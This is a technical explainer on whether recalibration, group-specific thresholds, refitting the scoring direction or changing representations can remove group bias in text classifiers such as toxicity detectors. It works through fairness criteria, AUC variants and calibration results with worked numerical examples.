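# Debiasing text classifiers: is recalibration enough, or must the scoring direction or the representation change?

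## How a text classifier scores a document and where its bias can sit

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into a fixed set of categories. Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, recruiters to match biographies to occupations, and schools to guess whether a person or a machine wrote an essay. With most classifiers, a language model turns the text into a list of numbers, a short formula turns the list into a score, and the operator acts on every text whose score passes a threshold. Chat models can do the same work, but more slowly and at greater cost. The older design is still in use, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists it among the current families of fast decision models, with content moderation as one application.

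These programs often make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. One example is the detection of toxicity, which *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would make someone want to leave a conversation. A toxicity classifier may flag harmless comments that mention gay people more often than harmless comments about gardening. Debiasing tries to remove such differences, but researchers disagree about how much of the classifier must change. Some adjust only the scores or the threshold, while others retrain part of the model or edit the numbers it computes. Which method is enough depends on where in the pipeline the difference arises.

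### One comment, from text to decision

The comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" is labeled "not toxic" in Civil Comments, a large public collection of online comments with human ratings. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, ran it through a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. The classifier gave the comment a 0.68 probability of being toxic, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so it flagged the comment.

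Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced the BERT model in *BERT* (2018). The model splits a text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special classification token in front. The base version then passes the sequence through 12 layers, each of which recomputes a vector for every token using all the others. The classification token's final vector, which contains 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the whole text. This vector is the representation, written h(x) for a text x.

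The last layer, called the head, turns the representation into a score. If the head is linear, the score is

s(x) = w·h(x) + b,

where w is another list of 768 numbers, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a constant. Changing b moves all scores by the same amount, and lengthening w stretches them. Only the direction of w, the scoring direction, fixes the order in which the head ranks texts. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then converts the score to a probability. For the comment about police shootings, 0.68 corresponds to a score of about 0.75, and because σ always rises, comparing the probability with 0.5 is the same as comparing the score with 0.

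Many implementations compute one score per label, but with two labels only the difference between the scores matters, and that difference also has the form w·h(x) + b. Some heads have more than one layer. According to a Hugging Face forum thread, *Classification Heads in BERT and DistilBERT for Sequence Classification*, the standard versions of both models put an extra layer before the final linear one. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) uses a plain linear layer. The formula covers both designs if h(x) is the vector that enters the last layer. It also covers newer set-ups. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) fits logistic regression, which uses the same formula, to the internal vectors of a 34-layer text-generating model.

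Suppose that naming a race shifts a comment's representation by the same vector d, whatever else the comment says. The score then changes by w·d. If w·d were 1.2, the same comment without the shift would score −0.45, a probability of 0.39, and would pass. The false alarm could have any of three sources. The threshold may be too low. The scoring direction w may have a positive component along d, even though another direction would separate toxic from harmless comments without one. Or the representation may place harmless remarks about race in the same region as abusive ones, in which case no choice of w can separate them.

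### Error rates, ranking and calibration

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of toxic comments that a classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, and the false-positive gap is the difference in that rate between groups. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold.

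The area under that curve, AUC, is the probability that a randomly drawn toxic comment scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. An AUC of 1.0 means some threshold separates the two classes perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC is attractive because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but this is also a weakness, since an operator has to pick one.

Calibration is a different property. Of all the comments that get a probability of 0.68, about 68% should turn out to be toxic. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the departure from this ideal with the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the n predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence, compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

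ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

A bin with average confidence 0.68 and accuracy 0.50 contributes 0.18 times its share of the data to the expected calibration error (ECE). In two-label tasks, ECE can mislead because "confidence" means confidence in the predicted label, whichever it is, so a comment with a 0.1 probability of toxicity lands in the same bin as a comment at 0.9. If 80% of the comments at 0.9 are toxic and none of those at 0.1 are, equal numbers of each give an accuracy of 0.9 and an ECE of zero, though both probabilities are off by 0.1. Binning by the probability of toxicity avoids this.

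Good ranking does not imply good calibration. Halving every probability leaves AUC unchanged but ruins the calibration of a well-calibrated classifier.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the fairness criteria that most later work uses. In the notation here, Ŷ = 1 means the classifier flags a comment, Y = 1 means the comment is toxic, and A is the group.

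- Demographic parity requires the same share of flags in each group: Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=1).
- Equalized odds requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in each group: Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=y) = Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=y) for y = 0 and y = 1.
- Equal opportunity keeps only the half of equalized odds that concerns people who merit the favourable outcome. In lending, those are the people who would repay. In moderation the favourable outcome is staying online, so equal opportunity comes down to equal false-positive rates.

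Equalized odds and demographic parity are different requirements. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all comments in the Civil Comments data are toxic, compared with about 28% of those that mention homosexuality. A classifier that made no mistakes on this data would satisfy equalized odds but badly violate demographic parity. To achieve parity, it would have to flag some harmless comments or miss some toxic ones.

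Calibration adds a further conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, show that if scores are calibrated within each group, the average scores for harmless and harmful cases cannot both be equal across groups unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Let π be a group's share of toxic comments, u the average probability given to its harmless comments and v the average given to its toxic ones. Calibration makes the group's overall average equal to π, so π = πv + (1 − π)u, which rearranges to u/(1 − v) = π/(1 − π). If u and v are the same in both groups, π must be too, unless u = 0 and v = 1. For example, if the base rates are 28% and 8% and toxic comments average 0.70 in both groups, harmless comments would have to average about 0.12 and 0.03 respectively. Anyone who asks for a "fair" classifier therefore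 has to say which of these properties to give up.

Measures computed only from the score, the outcome and the group cannot always locate a bias. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which these three quantities have exactly the same joint distribution, so no such measure can tell the situations apart. In one, the score adds a bonus for group membership to an otherwise neutral feature. In the other, the score is a single feature, such as wealth in a loan decision, that bears directly on the outcome and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge the two situations differently.

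### Ranking within a group and across groups

Overall AUC can hide a problem with a small group because most of the comment pairs it compares don't involve that group. Borkan and colleagues therefore compute AUC on selected subsets of the data. Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the group. BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments from outside the group with harmless comments from inside it, and a low value suggests false positives. BNSP AUC compares harmless comments from outside the group with toxic comments from inside it, and a low value suggests missed abuse.

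Six invented comments are enough to see how the measures work:

| Comment | Mentions the identity? | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | harmless | 0.10 |
| B | no | toxic | 0.60 |
| C | no | toxic | 0.80 |
| D | yes | harmless | 0.30 |
| E | yes | harmless | 0.68 |
| F | yes | toxic | 0.90 |

F outscores both D and E, so subgroup AUC is 2/2 = 1.0. F also outscores A, so BNSP AUC is 1.0. BPSN AUC compares B and C with D and E, and one of those four pairs is in the wrong order because E (0.68) outscores B (0.60), so BPSN AUC is 3/4. This pattern is characteristic of a level shift, in which a group's toxic and harmless comments all score too high by about the same amount. No single threshold classifies all six comments correctly, but thresholds of 0.5 for comments that don't mention the identity and 0.75 for those that do make no errors.

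If F's score drops from 0.90 to 0.50, BPSN AUC stays at 3/4 and BNSP AUC at 1.0, but subgroup AUC falls to 1/2 because F now ranks below E. This pattern is called overlap. The group's harmless comments score like toxic ones, and no threshold for the group separates the two well. Much of the disagreement about remedies is over which of these two patterns real classifiers show.

High values on all three measures do not guarantee equal treatment at the threshold in use. Borkan and colleagues give the example of a small shift in one group's scores, where some threshold still classifies every comment correctly and the AUCs stay near 1.0. An operator who picks a slightly lower threshold will flag harmless comments from that group only.

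The opposite error is to credit a method with removing a gap that a change of threshold would have removed. In the table as printed, a threshold of 0.5 catches all three toxic comments and flags one of the group's two harmless comments but none outside the group, so the false-positive gap is 50 percentage points. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the gap without changing the model, but the classifier then misses B. Any classifier reaches a gap of zero if it flags nothing. Classifiers should therefore be compared at matched recall, with each one's threshold set to catch the same share of toxic comments. Catching all three here requires a threshold below 0.60, which leaves a gap of at least 50 points unless the threshold drops below 0.10, where the classifier flags every comment in the table. Recall should also be checked within each group, because equal overall recall can hide a group whose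 toxic comments go undetected.

### The identity in the text and the identity of the author

"Bias against a group" can mean bias against texts about the group or against texts written by its members, and researchers do not always specify which. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person who wrote it. The Civil Comments annotations concern what a text is about. Raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", so the dataset's "Muslim" group consists of comments that mention Muslims, whoever wrote them.

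Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead studied bias against authors who write in African American English. In that dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". A classifier that scores the two sentences differently puts some writers at a disadvantage, even though neither sentence contains an identity word.

A program can search a text for mentions of an identity, though a word list will miss phrases such as "same-sex marriage". Identifying the writer's own group requires a different method. Sap and colleagues inferred dialect from word choice in one collection of tweets and used the writers' own survey answers in another. Any correction that treats groups differently inherits the errors made in identifying them.

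Author bias can also affect the labels. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was in, the raters were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. Every rate and AUC defined above assumes the labels are correct, so if raters mistook dialect for abuse, some texts counted as true positives are not abusive.

### What each remedy can alter

The remedies below take the labels as given, and they run from the end of the pipeline back towards the text.

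1. The threshold or the constant b. Adding 0.5 to b has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the score by 0.5.
2. The score scale, for every text alike. Platt scaling replaces s with a·s + c before the sigmoid and fits the two constants on held-out data. Temperature scaling divides s by one fitted number. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never descends, so it can merge neighbouring scores but cannot swap them. Together with a new threshold, increasing transformations of this kind make up group-blind recalibration.
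3. The score scale, group by group. Group-specific recalibration gives each group its own transformation or threshold, and the operator must know or infer the group at the moment of decision. Hardt and colleagues work out the best such thresholds, which sometimes include a coin toss between two of them.
4. The scoring direction, through weights or the loss. Reweighting gives some training examples more influence. Surana, for instance, weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, up to a cap. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. Such methods need group labels only during training.
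5. The scoring direction, through a refit. The engineer freezes h, discards the old w and b, and fits new ones, usually on data in which group and label are no longer linked.
6. The representation h itself. One can retrain the layers that produce it, or apply concept erasure, which edits h so that a given class of predictors can no longer read an attribute such as gender from it.

Steps 4 and 6 are less separate than they look in the list. Standard fine-tuning, as *BERT* describes it, adjusts all the parameters together, so a new loss changes h as well as w unless someone freezes the layers that compute h.

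In these terms, the dispute is about how much of the false-positive gap remains, and how many pairs of comments are still in the wrong order, after the best adjustment that a given step allows. This can be asked of any classifier, given two groups and a fixed recall. For group-blind recalibration, a short proof gives part of the answer. For the deeper steps, the answer depends on what the representation contains, which has to be found by experiment.

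## The case that adjusting scores and thresholds is enough

The least invasive remedy is to train the most accurate classifier possible and then, without changing it, give each group its own threshold. Researchers call this postprocessing, as opposed to preprocessing, which alters the training data, and in-processing, which alters the training itself. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) recommends this approach: "Take the best available unconstrained model and optimize over group-specific thresholds." An unconstrained model is one trained for accuracy alone.

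Defenders of recalibration claim that if the operator may treat groups differently, adjusting scores or thresholds separately for each group after training can achieve anything that training for fairness can. They do not claim that one new threshold for everybody will close a gap in error rates. Group-specific recalibration would be convenient, because postprocessing works even on a model whose insides the operator cannot see. It is also fast. Cruz and Hardt report that computing the thresholds usually takes a few seconds, while one in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as the underlying model alone.

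### One threshold per group

Hardt and colleagues call a classifier "derived" if its decision depends only on the score R, the group A and possibly a random draw. Two comments from the same group with the same score therefore have the same chance of being flagged, even if their wording differs. Fitting a derived classifier requires a sample with scores, groups and true labels, but running it requires only the score and the group.

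The construction starts with a separate ROC curve for each group. Each threshold corresponds to a point on its group's curve, and equal false-positive rates require points on the same vertical line. The operator picks a rate, say 10%, and reads off the threshold that produces it in each group. Such thresholds always exist if the curves have no jumps.

Equalized odds is harder because it also requires equal recall, so all groups must sit at the same point. Their curves may not cross anywhere useful. Suppose that at a false-positive rate of 10% the classifier catches 60% of the toxic comments that mention an identity, but 80% of the toxic comments that don't. For the comments that don't, it has these options:

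| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2% | 50% |
| Medium | 10% | 80% |
| Lenient | 42% | 100% |

None of these gives a false-positive rate of 10% and recall of 60%, but randomly mixing the strict and lenient thresholds does. If the operator applies the strict threshold with probability 4/5 and the lenient one with probability 1/5, the false-positive rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10%, and recall is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. In practice, the classifier flags everything above the strict threshold, a random fifth of what lies between the two, and nothing below the lenient one.

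Mixing thresholds in this way can reach any point in the convex hull of a group's ROC curve, and the best equalized-odds classifier lies on the upper-left edge of the region where the groups' hulls overlap. Every group therefore gets the performance of the group that the score serves worst. In the example, the coin toss makes the classifier miss abuse it could have caught, only to match its weaker performance on the worst-served group. Hardt and colleagues defend this as an incentive, because the operator bears the loss of accuracy and can respond by building a better classifier for that group. This defence suits a lender better than a website, where missed abuse also harms the people who read it.

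In their own case study, a lender's profit depended heavily on the choice of criterion. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and a hypothetical lender who makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. One threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalized odds, and 69.8% for demographic parity.

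In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) extend the method to more criteria, searching the same hulls for points that approximately satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Predictive parity requires that the same share of flagged comments be toxic in every group. On two standard tabular datasets, their method changed few of the original decisions and lost little accuracy.

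### Why a good enough score suffices

The theoretical argument for postprocessing starts with the ideal, or Bayes-optimal, score R* = Pr(Y=1 | X, A), the true probability that a comment is toxic given its content and its group. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best classifier satisfying equalized odds or equal opportunity can always be derived from R* and the group alone.

The proof replaces any classifier f that satisfies the criterion with a substitute that uses only R* and A. For a comment with an ideal score of 0.68, the substitute draws another comment at random from those in the same group with the same score, and returns f's decision on that one. Both comments have a 68% chance of being toxic, and once R* and A are fixed, the words carry no further information about the label. The substitute's decisions therefore have the same joint distribution with label and group as f's decisions.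 This gives the substitute the same expected loss and the same error rates in each group, so the best derived classifier is at least as good as f.

Real scores are not ideal, so a second theorem bounds the damage. If R̂ is the actual score, Ŷ the best classifier derived from it under the criterion, and Y* the best one derived from R*, then

E[loss(Ŷ)] ≤ E[loss(Y*)] + 2√2 · d(R̂, R*).

For each group, label and threshold t, the two scores may differ in the share of comments that exceed t. The distance d is the largest of these differences. When the loss is the error rate, a distance of 0.01 adds at most 2.8 percentage points to it. At a distance of 0.05 the limit is 14 points, which guarantees little for a classifier that already makes errors on 6% of comments.

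For text, the argument depends mostly on how close the score w·h(x) + b is to R*. The score can fall short because the representation has lost information from the comment, or because w makes poor use of what the representation contains. The theorem does not give the size of either shortfall. Hardt and colleagues also claim less for postprocessing than some of their followers do. They recommend better features and more data first, and postprocessing only when these are no longer an option.

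### When the group is only a probability

A moderator often doesn't know for certain which group a text belongs to. Menon and Williamson (2017) show in *The cost of fairness in classification* that, in this case, the optimal rule still compares the probability of the label with a threshold, but the threshold varies from text to text.

Let η(x) be the probability that comment x is toxic and g(x) the probability that it belongs to the group. A false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Flagging x rather than passing it changes the expected cost by c(1 − η(x)) − (1 − c)η(x), which simplifies to c − η(x). For demographic parity, Menon and Williamson treat the flag as if it were a guess about the group and reward the classifier when such guesses are bad. With weight λ and a second cost constant k, this adds λ(g(x) − k) to the cost of flagging. The best rule flags x whenever the total is negative,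 that is, whenever

η(x) > c + λ(g(x) − k).

With c = k = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.40 for a comment that is certainly outside the group and 0.60 for one that is certainly inside it. The rule therefore reduces to one threshold per group when group membership is known. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) adds that, for demographic parity between two groups, each group's threshold moves by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. If one group makes up 10% of the data, its threshold moves nine times as far as the other group's, in the opposite direction.

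If the group is uncertain, a comment with g(x) = 0.9 has a threshold of 0.58, and one with g(x) = 0.1 has a threshold of 0.42. If the first scores 0.55 and the second scores 0.45, only the second is flagged. This adjustment changes the order of the two comments without retraining the toxicity classifier, so it is not group-blind recalibration. It also requires a second model that estimates g(x) from the text. Menon and Williamson propose training the two models separately and combining their outputs. The correction reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on how closely η and g are aligned. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for tasks with many labels, in which the adjustment to each label's probability depends on the probabilities of the groups.

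### Eleven thousand models

By 2023 hundreds of papers claimed to improve on Hardt and colleagues' method. Cruz and Hardt suspected that many of the comparisons were unfair, for two reasons. Authors typically required postprocessing to make the groups' error rates exactly equal, while their own methods only had to make them approximately equal. The competing methods also started from different underlying models, so a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness might only have reflected a better model.

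They solve the second problem by "unprocessing". They take a model trained for fairness, keep its scores, and choose the group thresholds that minimise the loss with no fairness requirement. This recovers the unconstrained classifier implicit in the model, so its accuracy can be compared with that of other models.

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the data, 50 each of 20 algorithms, with randomly chosen settings. Four of the algorithms were ordinary: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 paired such models with one of five fairness methods.
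2. Unprocess all 1,000 on a validation set and pick the most accurate, ignoring fairness.
3. Return to that model's scores and find the best group thresholds for each permitted gap r, in steps of 0.01. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either recall or false-positive rate.
4. Compare the results on test data with all 1,000 original models.

Cruz and Hardt used six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million rows. Five came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with tasks such as predicting income or employment, and the sixth was a survey of medical spending. They ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with two. With the medical survey, this made 11 scenarios and 11,000 models. In every scenario, the most accurate model, once postprocessed, matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

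This is strong evidence, and stronger than the theorem alone, because nobody knew in advance whether real scores were close enough to optimal. But a fairness method may still be worth trying as a way to get better scores. In the main experiment, the most accurate model on three of the five census tasks came from a fairness method. Two of these models used a preprocessing step that removes correlations with race, and one used an in-processing method. Cruz and Hardt attribute these results to the methods finding more accurate scores, which is plausible, since otherwise these models would have done worse than the others after unprocessing.

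They did not test text or images. They suspect that postprocessing did so well because methods like gradient boosting come close to the Bayes-optimal score on tabular data, and the winning model used gradient boosting on all five census tasks. Their results were noisiest on the medical survey, the smallest dataset, where they think the scores may be further from optimal. They acknowledge that Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which postprocessing is not optimal, but they found none among their 11,000 models. A language model fine-tuned on a few thousand hand-labelled comments might be much further from optimal than the models they tested. The census data also recorded each person's race, whereas the operator of a text classifier usually has to infer the group, as with the group-adaptive thresholds that researchers have proposed for detectors of AI-written text. Even when the group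 is known, the law may forbid using it.

Two newer studies, which also used tabular data rather than text, reached roughly similar conclusions. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic records generated under a formal privacy guarantee. It found that postprocessing gave better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than preprocessing or in-processing, both of which were affected more by distortions in the synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether in-processing and postprocessing complement each other. Using income records and data from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, they trained neural networks with an in-processing method until the equalized-odds gap fell to a preset level, then switched to postprocessing. The combination's results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone, with slight gains in some cases.

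Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that in-processing corrects the representation while postprocessing corrects only the outputs. If so, one might have expected the benefits of the two corrections to add up. The experiment compared accuracy and fairness but did not examine representations, so the explanation remains a conjecture. The result is still evidence against the common assumption that two corrections must be better than one.

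### Many overlapping groups

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) provides some direct evidence from text, because it includes tests on Bias-Bios, a collection of biographies labelled by occupation. In-processing could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not reduce the gaps between groups as far as postprocessing did, especially with many labels. The paper's explanation is that the postprocessing problem can be solved exactly, while training a network under a fairness constraint may stop short of the goal. Postprocessing gave fairer results when the input probabilities were calibrated first.

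An engineer can easily calibrate scores for two groups that don't overlap by fitting a curve for each. But one comment may mention Muslims, women and immigrants, and the corrections for the three groups may conflict. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be calibrated in every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap.

The original algorithm divides the scores into bands and checks each combination of group and band, called a cell. If comments that mention women and score around 0.65 are toxic only 50% of the time, it lowers all the scores in that cell by 0.15. Then it checks every cell again, because the change may have miscalibrated another group, and it stops when no cell is off by more than a set tolerance. The process has to end. Correcting an average error of δ in a cell that holds a share m of the data lowers the mean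 squared error by mδ². For a cell with 5% of the comments and an error of 0.1, that is 0.0005. The mean squared error starts at 1 at most and cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm can make at most 2,000 corrections of that size. The predictor does become more complex, because each correction adds another function to it, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

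These corrections can reorder texts. In the example, a comment about women drops from 0.66 to 0.51, below a comment about gardening that stays at 0.58. Two comments about women can also swap places if only one of them belongs to a second group that needs correcting. Multicalibration can therefore change scores in ways that no single increasing transformation can, although it happens after training and people often classify it as recalibration.

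Calibrating scores within each group doesn't equalise error rates either. Cruz and Hardt show that if scores are calibrated this way, the same threshold minimises the loss for every group, namely the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. A moderator who thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss should flag every comment that scores above 0.8, whichever group it mentions. If base rates differ, that common threshold will generally leave the groups with different false-positive rates. It even breaks predictive parity, as Benger and Ligett emphasise in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), because one group's flagged comments may average 0.85 and another's 0.95. Someone still has to choose thresholds with the fairness criterion in mind. Benger and Ligett give an exact method for predictive parity, and *Multicalibrated Regression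 for Downstream Fairness* (2022) extends Hardt and colleagues' approach to intersecting groups, using multicalibration to guarantee accuracy.

To test how often multicalibration is worth the added complexity, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Two of the datasets were text: Civil Comments and Amazon Polarity, a set of product reviews labelled positive or negative. The models ranged from decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters. The researchers judged the results by the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

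On tabular data, simple neural networks were already about as well calibrated in every group as multicalibration algorithms could make them. The algorithms helped models that were badly calibrated to start with, and they could help large vision and language models. They worked best with plenty of data and needed careful tuning to avoid fitting noise. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which apply one curve to all texts, sometimes did nearly as well. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that on some tasks isotonic regression gave better multicalibration than holding back part of the training data for a separate correction.

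Hansen and colleagues' results give limited support to the idea that simple recalibration is enough for text. If one curve corrects calibration for every group, the groups must have been miscalibrated in mostly the same way. But the study measured calibration, not differences in false-positive rates between groups.

### Calibrating language models that act as judges

The most favourable recent result comes from a neighbouring task, using language models to judge which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges have known biases and may favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, or an answer written by a model from their own family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as miscalibration in a group. If a judge's confidence in the longer answer is 80% but people prefer that answer only 65% of the time, its scores for such pairs are 15 points too high.

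The method, CallM, does not retrain the judge. It takes the judge's stated confidence and a compressed version of the difference between the two answers' embeddings (vectors that a language model computes from them). A multicalibration algorithm then searches these inputs for regions where the judge is systematically wrong. The tests used five sets of human preferences, ranging from 709 to 73,900 comparisons. Compared with the raw judge, CallM cut the median calibration error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions among four earlier correction methods were 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively.

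Accuracy rose too, by 4.6 percentage points on average. Correcting the judge's confidence can raise accuracy by changing which answer it picks. Suppose the correction moves its confidence in the first answer from 0.45 to 0.60. If the new figure is right, switching to the first answer raises the chance of agreeing with the human from 40% to 60%. A perfectly multicalibrated correction raises the chance of agreement for every decision it changes, while an imperfect one loses some of that gain.

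CallM did all this without group labels. According to the theory behind it, part of the remaining bias depends on how much of the judge's error the embeddings fail to capture, multiplied by how much of the group membership they fail to capture, so this part is small if either amount is small. Adding explicit group labels reduced the remaining length bias by a further 32% on average. CallM was weaker on small datasets, where two specialised methods did better on position bias in one case, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. None of the rival methods in the main comparison retrained the judge, so the experiment does not show whether retraining would have done better.

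CallM is also only loosely a form of score adjustment. A derived classifier, as Hardt and colleagues define it, uses only the score and the group, whereas CallM in effect trains a second model on the content of the answers. Methods that applied one calibration curve to the judge's score, without the embeddings, left larger group errors than CallM did in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

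## What recalibration provably cannot change

Unlike group thresholds and CallM, group-blind recalibration uses only the score. A short proof shows that it doesn't change the order of the texts, so the false-positive gap at matched recall also stays the same.

### Why an increasing map changes so little

Let g be a strictly increasing function, so that replacing each comment's score s(x) with g(s(x)) keeps the comments in the same order. Platt scaling with a positive fitted slope, temperature scaling, and any change to the constant b all have this property. For any threshold t, s(x) ≥ t exactly when g(s(x)) ≥ g(t), so the recalibrated classifier with threshold g(t) flags the same comments as the old classifier with threshold t.

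Recalibration with g doesn't change the order of any pair of comments, so AUC, the share of toxic-harmless pairs in the right order, stays the same. So do subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC, which count pairs in selected subsets. Every point on the ROC curve also stays where it was, although a different threshold now produces it. If a threshold t catches 90% of toxic comments before recalibration, g(t) catches the same 90% afterward and wrongly flags the same harmless comments in every group, so the false-positive gap at 90% recall does not change.

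The proof still has to account for thresholds that share the same recall. For example, if no toxic comment scores between 0.5 and 0.6, every threshold in that interval has the same recall, but the false-positive rates may differ. The operator can then choose among those rates, and recalibration does not change which ones are available.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same invariance, long familiar in signal detection theory, to tools that predict violent re-arrest before trial. Recalibration does not change the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, and that ratio and the base rate together determine the share of flags that are correct. If police re-arrest 3% of defendants for violence, a tool must flag those defendants at about 32 times the rate of the others for half its flags to be correct. Pollanen puts the ratio for existing tools at 2 to 6. In Civil Comments,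 where 8% of comments are toxic, a classifier would need a ratio of 11.5 for half its flags to be correct.

Recalibration can still make the probabilities more truthful. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate what it can improve from what it can't. Let P be the probability a classifier reports, C the true share of toxic comments among those that receive the same P, and Q the true probability given the whole text. Then

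E[(P − Y)²] = E[(P − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The term with P − C is miscalibration. The term with C − Q is the information lost in reducing a text to a score, and Q(1 − Q) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses the whole text. Suppose half of all comments are of a kind that is toxic 90% of the time, the other half are of a kind that is toxic 10% of the time, and a classifier gives every comment a score of 0.5. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, and its squared error is 0.25, made up of 0 from miscalibration, 0.16 from lost information and 0.09 from remaining uncertainty. Recalibration can shrink only the miscalibration term, which is already zero, so removing the 0.16 requires a different score.

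### What ties do

Isotonic regression can merge scores, so its map need not be strictly increasing. Suppose a classifier scores two harmless comments at 0.30 and 0.68, and two toxic comments at 0.60 and 0.90. The harmless comment at 0.68 ranks above the toxic one at 0.60, so isotonic regression gives both of them 0.50, the share of toxic comments among the two. If a tied pair counts as half right, AUC rises from 3/4 to 7/8.

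This gain reflects no new information about the comments. An operator can only choose between tied comments at random, and could have achieved the same effect by choosing at random between two thresholds on the original score. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that this holds generally, because the ROC curve after isotonic regression is the convex hull of the original ROC curve on the data used for fitting. Hardt and colleagues already reach that hull by randomizing between thresholds.

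Merging scores can also worsen the ranking on new data, because it may tie two comments that were in the right order. In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, Manokhin (2026) reports that AUC fell by an average of 0.6% to 0.7% after adding Venn-Abers calibration, a method built on isotonic regression, to three gradient-boosting models on 30 tabular tasks. Ties probably explain at least part of the fall. Manokhin also states that AUC is unchanged under every non-decreasing map, which is too strong. A map that sends all scores to 0.5 is non-decreasing, but it reduces AUC to chance.

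### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed within each group of comments, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for harmless comments that don't mention an identity, 1 for harmless comments that do, and 2 for toxic comments, whether or not they mention one.

A threshold of 0.718 lies 1.282 standard deviations below the toxic average and catches 90% of toxic comments. It also flags 23.6% of the harmless ordinary comments and 61.1% of the harmless ones that mention the identity. No strictly increasing map of the scores changes either rate at 90% recall. Raising the threshold to 1.718 for all comments lowers the rates to 4.3% and 23.6%, but it also lowers recall to 61.1%.

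A separate threshold of 1.718 for comments that mention the identity equalizes the false-positive rates at 23.6%, but the classifier then catches only 61.1% of the toxic comments that mention it. Mentioning the identity raises the scores of harmless comments but not those of toxic ones, so the two kinds' scores overlap more among comments that mention the identity than among those that don't.

If the group's toxic comments instead follow N(3,1), the identity adds 1 to all of the group's scores, which is a level shift. The same threshold of 1.718 then catches 90% of the group's toxic comments. Hardt and colleagues call two groups' ROC curves "matching" if the curves coincide but different thresholds produce the same point. A level shift produces matching curves, so a separate threshold for each group can achieve equalized odds without randomizing decisions. Subgroup AUC is 0.76 with overlap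 and 0.92 with the level shift, while BPSN AUC is 0.76 in both cases.

Finally, the representation in the example with overlapping scores might contain a second feature that follows N(0,1) for harmless texts and N(2,1) for toxic ones in both groups. A threshold of 0.718 on this feature gives both groups a false-positive rate of 23.6% and a recall of 90%, and applying it doesn't require knowing the group.

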